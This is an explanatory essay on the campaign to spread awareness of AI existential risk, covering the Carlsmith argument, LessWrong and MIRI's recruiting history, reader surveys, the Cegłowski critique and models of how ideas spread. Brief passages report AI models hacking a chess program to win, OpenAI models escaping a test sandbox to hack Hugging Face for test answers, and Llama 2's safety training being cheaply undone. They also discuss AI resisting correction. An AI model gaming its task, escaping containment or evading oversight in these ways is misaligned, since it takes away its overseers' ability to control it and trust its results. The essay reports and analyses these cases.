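# Spreading awareness of AI risk through technical and online communities

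## The warning about advanced AI and the audiences advocates want to reach

Since about 2000, a loose network of researchers, writers and charities has tried to convince others that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Advocates call this possibility AI risk, a phrase that in everyday use also covers biased algorithms, job losses and misinformation. Much of their early effort targeted programmers, AI researchers, and readers of the blogs and forums where both groups talk. More recently, advocates have turned to a wider public, largely through online video.

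### The argument and the doubts about it

In its simplest form, the warning is that AI may come to exceed human ability, its goals may differ from those its developers intended, and such a system could be hard to correct or stop.

A standard longer version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, and the philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, put a label on each so that critics could say which one they reject:

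1. Possibility: by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: systems with the intended goals are much harder to build than systems without them that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power seeking: some of these misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
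5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

All six premises must hold, so their probabilities multiply. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough figure and arrived at about 5%, later raised to above 10%. Small differences compound quickly. A reader who gives every premise 60% gets just under 5%, while one who gives every premise 90% gets 53%, though both think each premise more likely than not. Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

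Doubts about the first step used to centre on things AI would never do, and many of those predictions have proved wrong. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that ranks loss of control among the world's most pressing problems, gives an example in its guide *Loss of control*. In 2022, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that systems trained on text would never be able to work out what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. Many models now do this easily. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) raise a stronger objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but they expect it to remain a tool that people control rather than become a highly autonomous superintelligence, something like a separate species. Advocates answer that companies already sell AI agents that plan, write and test software with little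 supervision, and that competition will push companies further in this direction. The dispute is therefore more about how much people will hand over to AI than about how capable it will become.

The second step depends on how developers make these systems. They train a system on huge amounts of data, then reward or penalise its outputs, rather than writing its goals by hand, so it can end up with goals they didn't intend. Some AI models, asked to win at chess, hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI to win a simple video game race in which a coin always lay along the route. When they moved the coin, the AI went after it and sometimes lost. Neither failure is dangerous. The worry comes from combining such failures with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a system can reach almost any long-term goal more easily if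 it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and gains resources. A system with the wrong goal would then have a reason to resist correction.

Critics dispute that last inference. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that training doesn't favour secret plotting, because plotting doesn't improve performance on the task. Richard Ngo points out that power is only worth seeking for large-scale or long-term goals, which AI systems may not acquire. 80,000 Hours replies that the market will demand AI systems with long-term goals, such as one that runs a company for years. Belrose and Pope still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%.

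The usual objection to the third step is that people could simply switch the system off, or never build it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the claim that humanity will pass several checkpoints where it could intervene: whether to build a superintelligence, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give AI access to weapons, and whether to pull the plug. They consider the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists weak, because such a system would by definition out-plan and out-persuade the people guarding them. That reply depends on the strongest version of the first step. People might well be able to stop a system that is only somewhat more capable than they are and still depends on power stations and chip factories that humans run. The reply also doesn't apply to the earlier checkpoints, which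 advocates themselves rely on. Swoboda and colleagues read the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in AI development, as an application of the same idea.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of real systems, covering eight relevant properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three members of the team independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered all of it, and would carry over to real use. No study scored high on the last criterion. Their verdict was "weakly plausible", which grades the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Half of the six authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which might be expected to bias them towards alarm, so their modest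 verdict is more credible. But the review covers systems only up to mid-2025. Since then, 80,000 Hours reports, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke out of their isolated test environment, without being asked to, and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to a cybersecurity test. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours concedes that there is no substantial evidence yet of AI systems pursuing open-ended long-term goals or systematically trying to undermine human control.

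Some critics dispute the priority given to extinction risk rather than the steps of the argument for it. They say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now and lets technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues find this largely unsupported, since lawmakers kept acting on deepfakes, bias and fraud while the extinction debate grew. They do allow for some trade-offs between addressing extinction risk and addressing present harms.

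Counting converts cannot settle any of these disputes. An idea can spread because it is true, or because it is frightening, well funded or well told. Opinion about AI also shifts for poor reasons. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a surge of interest in their own sceptical essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They call this strange, even though it gained them readers, because one product should not change anyone's view of AI's whole trajectory. The same caution applies when their opponents gain support, and a campaign's failure is not evidence against its message either.

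### Four audiences

Working programmers write and maintain software of every kind, and most never work on advanced AI. AI researchers are a much smaller group who design and train those systems. Users of online forums overlap with both groups but also include students, philosophers and hobbyists. Members of the general public vote, buy products and make complaints, and most have no technical background.

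*Convince programmers to refuse to work on risky AGI projects*, a 2012 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, made an early case for starting with programmers. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The commenter mainly argued that programmers had bargaining power, because companies needed them so badly that anyone who refused unsafe work would still have plenty of other jobs available. Programmers also spent their time online, where a message could reach them cheaply, and the commenter expected them to grasp the danger faster than most people because they already thought about such things. The commenter proposed guidelines for judging from the inside whether a project was safe, a confidential hotline, a website where people could anonymously declare an intention to strike, and perhaps a union.

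The writer Gwern objected that herding programmers is like herding cats, and doubted the plan could work if it meant convincing more than about 100,000 people. The United States alone had between 1.2 and 1.45 million programmers. But the plan depended on only those who could build AGI, and another commenter in the same thread, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, guessed that about 10,000 researchers worked in AI-related fields, well under Gwern's limit. This suggests that "programmers" was too broad a target and that AI researchers were the group with leverage, provided employers could not easily replace those who refused. The bargaining argument has also weakened as AI agents have taken over much of the coding.

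The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the danger of advanced AI seriously. Some groups are now paying video creators to reach the wider public. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told the newspaper that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public".

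### From hearing to acting

Miotti's phrase describes only one possible goal of a campaign. Awareness means having heard the claim that AI could be catastrophic, whether or not one believes it. Agreement means accepting the claim, or accepting that the risk deserves priority. Salience is how much the issue matters to a person compared with other issues. A campaign might also want people to act, by taking jobs in AI safety, refusing to do capabilities work (research that makes AI more powerful rather than safer), or putting pressure on politicians.

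Dominik, an invented example, is a programmer who maintains claims software for an insurer. He watches a video about AI risk, which makes him aware of the issue. A month later a colleague sends him a long essay, and he decides that the argument is probably right. But if someone asked him that evening what worries him, he would talk about his mortgage and the layoffs on the floor below. He agrees with the argument, but the issue has almost no salience for him. Even if a second essay made him lose sleep over it, he would not change careers, because he has no training in machine learning and two children to support. He cannot refuse capabilities work because nobody has offered him any. He can sign a petition, which takes thirty seconds. His sister signs it too, without having read the argument, because she dislikes technology billionaires.

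The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI. This is a problem of salience, which more awareness may not fix. The LessWrong post *On Raising Awareness* describes many smart people, much closer to the subject, who are interested in the problem but do nothing about it.

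Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests with hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can attract only a limited number of people, and that the movement should build a broad coalition out of existing anger at AI companies and their owners. Such a coalition could produce political pressure even if its members agreed on very little about AI risk, so whether it counts as a success depends on what the campaign wanted to achieve.

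### The main strategies

Advocates have tried at least six approaches.

- Some teach careful reasoning first, in the hope that better reasoners will see the force of the argument and have something useful to contribute.
- Others write technical papers and talk to AI researchers one at a time.
- Forums let newcomers argue with committed members for months or years.
- Fiction draws in people who would not open an essay on AI.
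- Groups with money pay for videos, either their own or those of creators who already have an audience.
- Petitions and open statements collect names, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023 when hundreds of AI scientists and other notable figures signed one sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

One contributor to *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* wanted volunteers in business suits covered with happy-face stickers to ask strangers whether they had seen a runaway robot that was trying to make them happy. Another reply in that thread supported raising awareness because nobody can tell in advance which AI project will be the dangerous one. A strategy aimed at particular projects will therefore probably miss it, while a warning that reaches every project has a better chance.

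### What the evidence can show

Forum posts, essays and grant reports record what advocates did and what they hoped for, but they are weak evidence that anyone else changed their mind, because most of the people who write them already believed the warning. Theories of how ideas spread can explain why a message catches on in one network but not in another, but only if people behave as the theories assume.

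Surveys measure how many people have heard or accept the warning at a given date, but they seldom show why. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on catastrophic AI risks in 2022, and a 2025 analysis counted 1,100. Campaigns ran throughout those years, but ChatGPT was also released then, so the figures don't show how much of the increase the campaigns caused. Experiments are better at identifying causes because researchers randomly assign who sees a message. However, most measure what people say shortly afterwards, which doesn't show whether they will change careers.

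Audience figures are easy to gather but also easy to misread. Visit counts, for example, can include a thousand visits by one keen reader. *Convince programmers to refuse to work on risky AGI projects* notes that LessWrong had received more than 10 million visits, eight times the number of American programmers, and concludes that most of those programmers might already have heard of the danger. But the forum had about 13,000 registered users, who would have made up roughly 1% of American programmers even if all of them had been in that group.

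Case reports can show that something happened at least once, such as a warning that backfired, but not how often it happens. Earlier campaigns among scientists and programmers have known outcomes, but they involved different technologies and employers. A campaign's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is the hardest to measure. A researcher who took up safety work after reading a forum in 2021 might have done so anyway two years later, when the subject was widely covered in newspapers.

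## Recruiting through mailing lists, blogs and forums

The organised effort to spread the warning started with a charity and an email list. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then about 20, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines more intelligent than people make the future impossible to foresee. At about the same time, Yudkowsky opened SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how startling people find ideas about future technology. He meant the list for people who no longer found such ideas startling.

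A mailing list gathers people who are already interested and does little to persuade anyone else. In early 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent years trying to launch a movement directly around the Singularity and that "it just wasn't getting traction".

From 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a larger audience by writing about errors of judgement rather than AI risk on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His essays there, later known as the Sequences, covered probability, psychology and philosophy. In 2009 he moved to LessWrong, a new site where readers could write their own posts and vote on everyone else's.

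### Teaching reasoning first

Yudkowsky explained the change of plan to the mathematician John Baez in a 2011 interview. He had spent a few years "beating my head against the wall trying to get other people involved", and had decided to teach the basics people needed to follow the advanced arguments. His example was an imaginary charity, the Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens. He said that saving the world through AI research can't compete with it unless the audience knows about scope insensitivity (concern barely rises when the number of victims rises), the affect heuristic (people judge a thing by how it makes them feel) and marginal expected utility (how much good one more hour or dollar would do, allowing for the chance that it does none).

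This approach assumes that people reject the warning because of a few common errors, which a teacher can correct without mentioning AI. Yudkowsky's evidence was that the institute had grown faster and attracted "more interesting people" since he began. This is weak evidence that the lessons worked, because the blogs also gave him a much bigger readership, and those readers may just have liked him. A popular blog on any subject might have done as much for its author's charity.

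He had described the recruiting plan more bluntly in 2009, saying he would first produce rationalists, his word for people who reason well and act on the result, and then try to recruit some of them. He meant only some, because he thought that anyone who taught reasoning purely to gain recruits would teach it badly, so he had to be willing to let most of his pupils do other things. At his request, LessWrong opened with a two-month ban on discussing the Singularity and "friendly AI", his term for AI that is safe for humanity.

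His reasons were partly editorial. He admitted that he had filled Overcoming Bias with the subject, and he didn't want a forum for a general audience to become so narrow that it disappeared. He also thought the topic could harm people's mental health. This fear gained some support in 2010 from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that distressed some LessWrong readers.

Yudkowsky's oddest reason concerned motivation. Outsiders can do little to help with AI research, but people who care about good reasoning can hand out flyers, hold events or write to newspapers. Someone who thinks a flyer helps both causes ought to be more eager to hand it out. In practice, Yudkowsky found that the prospect of building the AI made all the preliminary work seem dull.

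The readers who replied wanted different things. One had come two months earlier for the AI material and begged him to bring it back. Another thought he advertised self-improving AI too much. A third plainly knew the argument about friendliness, but it had not changed what they would do. They wrote that anyone with concrete ideas for a strong AI should start coding, or at least that they would do so themselves, and would worry about friendliness only if the AI worked well enough to raise the question.

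The ban also did not make LessWrong neutral. A later commenter wanted the site to separate from the institute. Another asked why no other cause was recruiting there, although Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that others were welcome.

### What the institute counted as success

In 2011 the institute described its work to the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky took notes. One of its activities was "evangelism", which meant getting more people interested and laying the groundwork for a team that would one day build friendly AI. It also did theoretical research and tried to publish in academic journals, mainly to raise its standing. All this cost about $500,000 a year. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

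Karnofsky accepted much of the argument, but he noticed that the famous people who should have been able to judge it mostly ignored it, and that the well-placed people he knew personally mostly disagreed with it. Many impressive people spoke at the institute's conferences, but few endorsed its mission.

The institute responded by citing Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, found none, and become a donor. His support is better evidence than a bare endorsement because he had looked for reasons to say no. But Karnofsky argued, plausibly, that good rebuttals were lacking because the people best able to write them were not paying attention.

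As validation, the institute also reported that Google had hired "a friend of the community" for its AGI team and might soon hire another. This showed that someone in the institute's circle was good enough for Google to hire, but not that anyone at Google had accepted the warning. It is also unclear whether advocates should have welcomed the news. A worried employee might make an AGI team more careful or just help it build AGI sooner. The same doubt applies to the AI laboratories that people later founded because they took the warning seriously.

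Karnofsky wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents or commercial products. The institute replied that releasing knowledge useful for building AGI could work against its mission. He suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, but the institute still disagreed. Because of its beliefs, it avoided the kind of work that might have impressed the technical people it wanted to reach.

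Karnofsky published his fuller criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the following year. He first showed a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or mistakes that the institute had never answered in clear argumentative writing. The lack of such writing was a large gap for an institute that had spent a decade trying to win people over.

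### A novel as a way in

Yudkowsky's best recruiting tool may have been *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a story he published free online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. It retells J. K. Rowling's books with a hero who grows up in a scientist's home and investigates magic by experiment.

LessWrong's 2012 reader survey got 1,195 responses. Of these respondents, 262 (22%) had come to the site through the novel, 265 had been there since Overcoming Bias, and 147 had come through a friend. Only 20 named Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, and 15 named Reddit.

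The novel kept bringing people to LessWrong long after it ended. In the 2023 survey, 28.5% of respondents had found the site through it. Among people who had joined in the previous five years, the figure was 21.5%, still more than for any other source. The blogs of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander came next, with 18.5%.

These percentages cover only people who stayed long enough to fill in a survey, so they leave out those who enjoyed the novel but never visited the forum and those who visited once and left. They also measure arrivals at a forum about reasoning, not agreement about AI.

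### What the readers believed and did

Even on the forum where advocates had the most time to make their case, most respondents to the 2012 survey did not think AI was the most likely catastrophe. When asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, 23% chose engineered pandemics, 14.5% chose environmental collapse, and 13.5% chose unfriendly AI, just ahead of nuclear war. These figures don't measure how many accepted the warning, because a reader could take AI risk seriously and still rank something else higher.

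Fewer still acted. Respondents gave an average of $309 a year to the institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related organisation that teaches reasoning, but at least three-quarters of those who answered had given nothing. Yudkowsky had expected to recruit only a fraction of his pupils, so this was not a failure by his own standard.

LessWrong readers also may not have learned much about reasoning. The survey asked them to guess the birth year of Thomas Bayes, the statistician whose theorem recurs throughout the Sequences, and to say how confident they were of being within 20 years. People who were about 50% sure were right only 17% of the time, and longer-standing members did no better. One commenter pointed out that a single question proves little, because any question that is harder than it looks makes people seem overconfident, and that the previous year's results had been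 good. The test can't show that LessWrong readers reasoned badly, but it doesn't support the idea that they had learned to reason better than other people.

The share of LessWrong survey respondents who gave AI as their field did rise, from 3.3% in 2012 to 15.6% in 2023. The number rose from 39 to 82, although the 2023 survey was less than half the size. Either the forum had drawn in AI workers or some of its readers had become AI workers, and the surveys can't be used to tell which. AI employment also grew enormously over those years, and would have done so without LessWrong.

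### The proposal to organise programmers

The 2012 proposal to persuade programmers to refuse unsafe AGI work was an attempt to use this readership to put pressure on companies. It came up in a discussion of investment, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, which opened with the news that investors had put $15 million into Vicarious, an AI start-up. The original poster imagined that this would set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years, enough to pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research, and admitted to "being very scared". Another member replied that AI-related fields already produced at least 10,000 person-years of work every year, so the new money would add little. Others answered that most of that work had nothing to do with AGI.

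The refusal plan accounts for programmers who might not know whether there is anything to refuse, because managers often show employees only a small part of a project and reassure them about the rest. The plan's guidelines and hotline would help these programmers, and its strike website would also let them read how others had taken action. The union could demand that the company let in outside inspectors and disclose everything relevant to safety.

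The author, who had worked in sales after the dot-com crash, also thought advocates should ask programmers questions that led them through each part of the decision, instead of lecturing them. Advocates should test whether this worked before paying to do it on a large scale. Testing was sensible, since everyone in the thread was guessing what programmers believed.

The same member suggested that 100,000 open-source programmers pledge to drop their own work and build a safer, free competitor if a company began a reckless AGI project. Gwern thought that was the most people anyone could hope to organise. A critic raised a worse problem, that a working AGI might be easy to turn into a weapon and much less useful for defence, in which case giving everyone a copy would be a disaster.

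Some members worried more about how such plans would look than about whether they would work. One wrote that if anybody associated with LessWrong or the institute did anything to hinder research, the community would at best get a "crank label" and at worst a visit from the FBI. The comment was part of an argument about sabotage, which several people in the thread had raised and others had condemned, but its wording also covered lawful refusals. Someone replied sarcastically that it was apparently better to let an AI destroy everything than to have people think badly of LessWrong.

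The sarcasm was fair, but the worry had some basis. Recruits and critics read the same threads on a public forum, including the worst comments. One newcomer said that such talk had put them off posting, and that they would probably leave if it became more common. Another reader said the thread made them think it more likely, though still not very likely, that LessWrong was a dangerous doomsday cult. Gwern had similar trouble that year with an essay arguing that governments could delay the emulation of human brains on computers by regulating chip factories. Some readers took it as a call for terrorism, and another member said that one of them quit the site. Gwern rewrote the summary and changed the title.

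For years afterwards, many people concerned about AI risk dismissed actively slowing AI down, though they commonly agreed that one shouldn't speed it up. Refusing to do capabilities work is one way to avoid speeding it up, and the best guide to whether such refusals would achieve anything is what happened when scientists and programmers refused other kinds of work.

### How many programmers could have heard

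The 2012 survey allows a rough check of the plan author's guess that LessWrong, with 10 million visits, might already have reached most of the 1.2 to 1.45 million American programmers.

In that survey, 29% of respondents gave practical computing as their field, and a little over half lived in the United States. If the 10 million visits followed the same pattern, with half of them American, American programmers made about 1.45 million of them. The number of people who made those visits depends on how often each person came back.

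| Visits per reader (assumed) | American programmers reached | Share of all American programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29,000 | 2% |
| 10 | 145,000 | 10–12% |
| 2 | 725,000 | 50–60% |

The author's guess holds only if the typical reader visited about twice and noticed the AI material. A minority of regulars can account for most of a website's visits, even though most visitors leave quickly. The typical survey respondent spent ten minutes a day on LessWrong, and someone who visits daily reaches 50 visits in under two months. The first row is therefore more accurate than the last.

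Even 2% may be too high. Some of the 29% were students rather than working programmers, and people who complete a very long survey are more committed, and probably more technical, than casual visitors. The same method also gives an implausibly high number of AI researchers. At 50 visits each, 10 million visits represent 200,000 people, and 3.3% of them would be 6,600 people in AI. That is about two-thirds of the forum's own guess at the number of AI researchers. If that many had been reading LessWrong, Karnofsky would probably not have found the experts ignoring the institute.

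Programmers could also have come across the idea in films, newspapers or the books of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicted a singularity around 2045. Most of them may well have heard some version of it, but LessWrong is unlikely to be the reason.

### The charge that programmers believe for bad reasons

*Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) is an entertaining portrayal of people who worry about AI risk as cranks. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave it as a talk at a conference in Zagreb and posted it on his website, Idle Words. He took the main title from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that had done much to spread the warning about AI.

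Cegłowski distinguishes two ways of judging a strange claim. His example is people in robes who come to the door and say a UFO will land in two years. A listener taking the inside view examines their arguments. A listener taking the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and concludes that they are a cult, even if their arguments seem irrefutable. Cegłowski had learned to distrust his own judgement because radio shows about conspiracies regularly terrified him as he drove home at night.

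He then explains why AI risk would appeal to programmers even if it were false. It rewards their skill at following long chains of abstract reasoning, which they are proud of, and no experiment can interrupt them. "AI risk is string theory for computer programmers," he writes. Enthusiasts admire outlandish conclusions as a sign of courage. The idea also offers committed atheists the comforts of religion, including a god they can build themselves and several routes to immortality. It lets programmers see their work as the most important in the world, ahead of work on malaria or war, with a few clever people as the heroes. Meanwhile, he argues, the industry neglects the harm it is already doing through surveillance and careless automated systems.

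MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) goes through 22 of Cegłowski's arguments. Its main answer is that a question about technology can't be settled by examining the psychology of believers. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and the only way to tell them apart is to look at the arguments and results. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. An argument from appearances applies equally to unusual claims that are true and ones that are false, so it can't show which are true.

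MIRI is right about the question of truth, but Cegłowski has a narrower point that MIRI's reply doesn't refute, and it bears directly on recruitment. If an idea attracts a certain kind of person whether or not it is true, winning over many people of that kind is weak evidence that it is true. Newcomers who can't assess the technical argument also have little to go on except appearances. MIRI accepts that appearances are useful up to a point, and names ten well-known AI researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, to show that its side looks respectable.

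Cegłowski says that anyone who accepts AI risk has to take on a whole set of other beliefs, and is likely to think that we live in a computer simulation. MIRI replies that such beliefs may cluster but remain separate. In the 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, people who gave higher odds to one science-fiction idea did tend to give higher odds to others, and to catastrophic risks. Yet the typical respondent put the chance that we live in a simulation at 10%, and fewer than 4% had signed up to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope of revival. Readers found these ideas more plausible than most people would, but few held the full set. This counts only modestly against Cegłowski, since many of the same readers also had doubts about AI.

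Some readers had noticed the resemblance to a religion themselves. When the survey, four years before the talk, asked them to describe LessWrong in 140 characters, several called it a cult. One wrote, "They're kind of like a cult, but that doesn't make them wrong", which is roughly MIRI's reply.

Cegłowski's complaint about experiments has aged worst. In 2017 MIRI conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem", but researchers now test real systems for deception and resistance to shutdown, though results so far are mixed. He also argued that progress came from feeding huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which left nothing for a machine to improve in itself. He was right about the data, but systems built that way now write and test software. People are still discovering the talk. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*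 (2026) recommended it in June.

### Offering researchers a problem to solve

Four months before Cegłowski spoke, a group from Google, OpenAI and two universities published a paper that avoided most of his objections. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, examined how machine-learning systems could fail by accident, using a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal did not include keeping vases intact. It might cover a mess instead of cleaning it if its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess. It might try something dangerous while learning, like putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The paper also covered how people could supervise a system when checking all its work was impractical, and how a system should behave in settings unlike those it was trained in.

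As outreach, this reversed Yudkowsky's order, in which people would learn to reason, then accept the argument about AI, and then perhaps work on the problem. A machine-learning researcher could start on the vase problem without believing anything about extinction. MIRI described the agenda as focusing on problems that were easier to tackle in present or near-future systems but still seemed relevant to much more powerful ones. MIRI's own researchers leaned towards the question of how to build a safe AI with unlimited computing power, which few working engineers had reason to ask.

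The approach requires much less of a new recruit and produces results that other researchers can test, but it also makes it harder to tell what recruits believe. Someone who works on the vase problem may think that AI could end humanity, or may just want a robot that doesn't break things. Growth in safety research is therefore a poor measure of agreement with the warning. MIRI may not have minded, since it wanted a larger share of researchers working on these problems and hoped that within ten years the work would "just feel like normal research".

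### After ChatGPT

Discussion on LessWrong also became more practical once the public could use advanced AI. Researchers classified 884 posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They distinguished abstract risk, in which an AI itself causes a disaster by pursuing its own goals, from tangible risk, in which people misuse existing systems. One post about tangible risk reported that a single graphics processor and less than $200 were enough to undo the safety training of Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download.

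The team wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk, and a program assigned each post to the kind it resembled more closely. On a test set of 40 posts, the program matched the team's agreed classification 85% of the time. The share of posts about tangible risks rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% afterwards. GPT-4's release the following March increased the share by a smaller amount.

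Some of this rise may come from a change in vocabulary. One of the example sentences for tangible risk was about getting ChatGPT to produce harmful content, so posts written after its release could score as more tangible for mentioning it, even where members were applying an old argument to a new product. The study also has no comparison group, and the forum might already have been moving toward tangible risks. Even after the change, the program classed about 60% of posts as abstract.

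The researchers concluded that the same community had shifted its attention, rather than split into camps, because most authors wrote posts of both kinds. But the overlap depends on which posts are counted. 94% of authors appeared in both groups when the researchers included posts that the program had trouble classifying, but only 2.3% did when they kept just the clearest posts.

LessWrong's audience is now far larger than when its members debated how to reach programmers. In 2025 the site had about 1.7 million visits a month, so it received as many in six months as in its first three and a half years. Recruiters were responsible for little of this growth, since by then hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT and newspapers covered AI every day.

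## Models of how ideas spread through networks

Some readers found LessWrong through friends, and more found it through Yudkowsky's novel. A friend passes an idea to a few people at a time, while a popular novel spreads it from one source to thousands. Diffusion researchers, who study how ideas and habits move through a population, have modeled both routes, and their models lead to different conclusions about which one a campaign should rely on.

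### Spread by a single contact

The simplest model treats an idea like a cold. One contact is enough to pass it on, which makes it a simple contagion. Suppose that everyone who shares a post reaches k other people, and that a share p of those people share it in turn. Each sharer then produces R = kp new sharers on average. One starting sharer leads to R more, who lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total is

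1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is above 1, each round of sharing tends to be bigger than the last, and the post can keep spreading until few new people are left to reach.

If each sharer reaches 20 people (k = 20) and 3% of them pass the post on, R is 0.6 and one starting sharer leads to an average of 2.5 sharers, counting the first. If 4.5% pass it on, R is 0.9 and the total is 10. A 50% increase in the sharing rate has quadrupled the number of sharers, which is why a campaigner might spend weeks on the wording. The gain is this large only when R is close to 1. Raising the sharing rate from 1% to 1.5%, also a 50% increase, raises the total only from 1.25 sharers to 1.43.

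Most real messages are far from the steep part of the curve. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) traced how seven things spread, including news stories and videos on Twitter, an online game and a paid phone service. They counted deliberate acts, such as posting a link or buying phone credit, but not just seeing a link. In most of the seven cases, around nine in ten starting acts led nobody else to follow. Fewer than 4% of the chains went beyond one step. The average chain contained between 1.1 and 1.4 people, which puts R between about 0.1 and 0.3 if the formula holds.

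An average like this could hide a few very large cases. Bird flu has probably jumped to humans many times and usually infected almost nobody, but the 1918 pandemic infected hundreds of millions. The study looked for an equivalent and found none. Only 1% to 6% of adopters were more than one step away from someone who had started independently.

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, then searched about a billion chains on Twitter, enough to include very rare events. The average size was 1.3, and about one chain in 4,000 reached 100 people. They described the shape of these large chains by the average number of steps between any two people in the chain, which is about 2 when everyone copies the same source. Even for pictures and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the typical average was below 3. Popularity depended mainly on the size of the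 biggest single broadcast. For petitions, the typical average was between 7 and 8, about what a branching tree three or four generations deep would produce. The researchers suspected that petitions had fewer large accounts to promote them. Advocates who collect signatures may therefore get more from word of mouth than those who make videos, though longer chains don't necessarily reach more people.

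Facebook's data showed exactly whose post each person had reshared, which researchers studying Twitter mostly had to infer. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, examined about a billion posts reshared around the 2020 American election. Only 1.2% of the posts reached 100 reshares, but they drew 54.5% of the views. Most of their reshare chains were less than five steps deep. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false, however, relied more on long, narrow chains of ordinary users, probably because Facebook's penalties for repeated falsehoods fell on pages and groups rather than individual users. Long chains can therefore carry a message to millions, but they seem to matter most when large channels are restricted.

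The formula also assumes that everyone reaches a similar number of people, but some Twitter accounts had tens of millions of followers. A post that is dying out can revive if it reaches one of them. A reader of Messy Matters' *This Post Won't Go Viral*, Goel's plain-language account of the first study, was puzzled because two links they had shared that week had each travelled several steps. Both had passed through a friend to the friend's professor, the economist Tyler Cowen, who has a large audience. Other readers pointed out a real gap in the data, which missed offline conversations such as a friend's recommendation over dinner.

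For awareness, the number of viewers matters more than the number of sharers. At k = 20 and p = 1%, a starting sharer reaches 20 people directly, and later shares reach about 5 more. A campaign with figures like these gains much more from a starting sharer with a larger audience than from resharing, which supports the decision to pay established creators. Viewers don't necessarily come to agree with what they see. One of the papers in Tech Policy Press's *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* reports that reshares spread political news further without detectably changing beliefs.

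### When one contact is not enough

Another reader of Goel's post had been on a palaeolithic diet for nine months. Many of the reader's close friends had seen the results, adopted the diet and begun persuading their own friends, but the reader had very little success persuading more distant contacts. Changing one's diet takes more effort than clicking a button, and people may want to see someone they trust do it first.

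The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed in 1978 that people have thresholds, meaning that each person acts only after a certain number of others have. His best-known example was a riot, but the model also applies to engineers refusing to work on a project. Suppose an AI company has 100 engineers. One would refuse an unsafe project alone, another would refuse if one colleague had, another if two had, and so on up to an engineer who waits for the other 99. All of them end up refusing. If the engineer who needs one colleague were replaced by somebody who needs two, the first engineer would refuse and nobody would follow, even though a survey of opinion would find almost no difference between the two groups.

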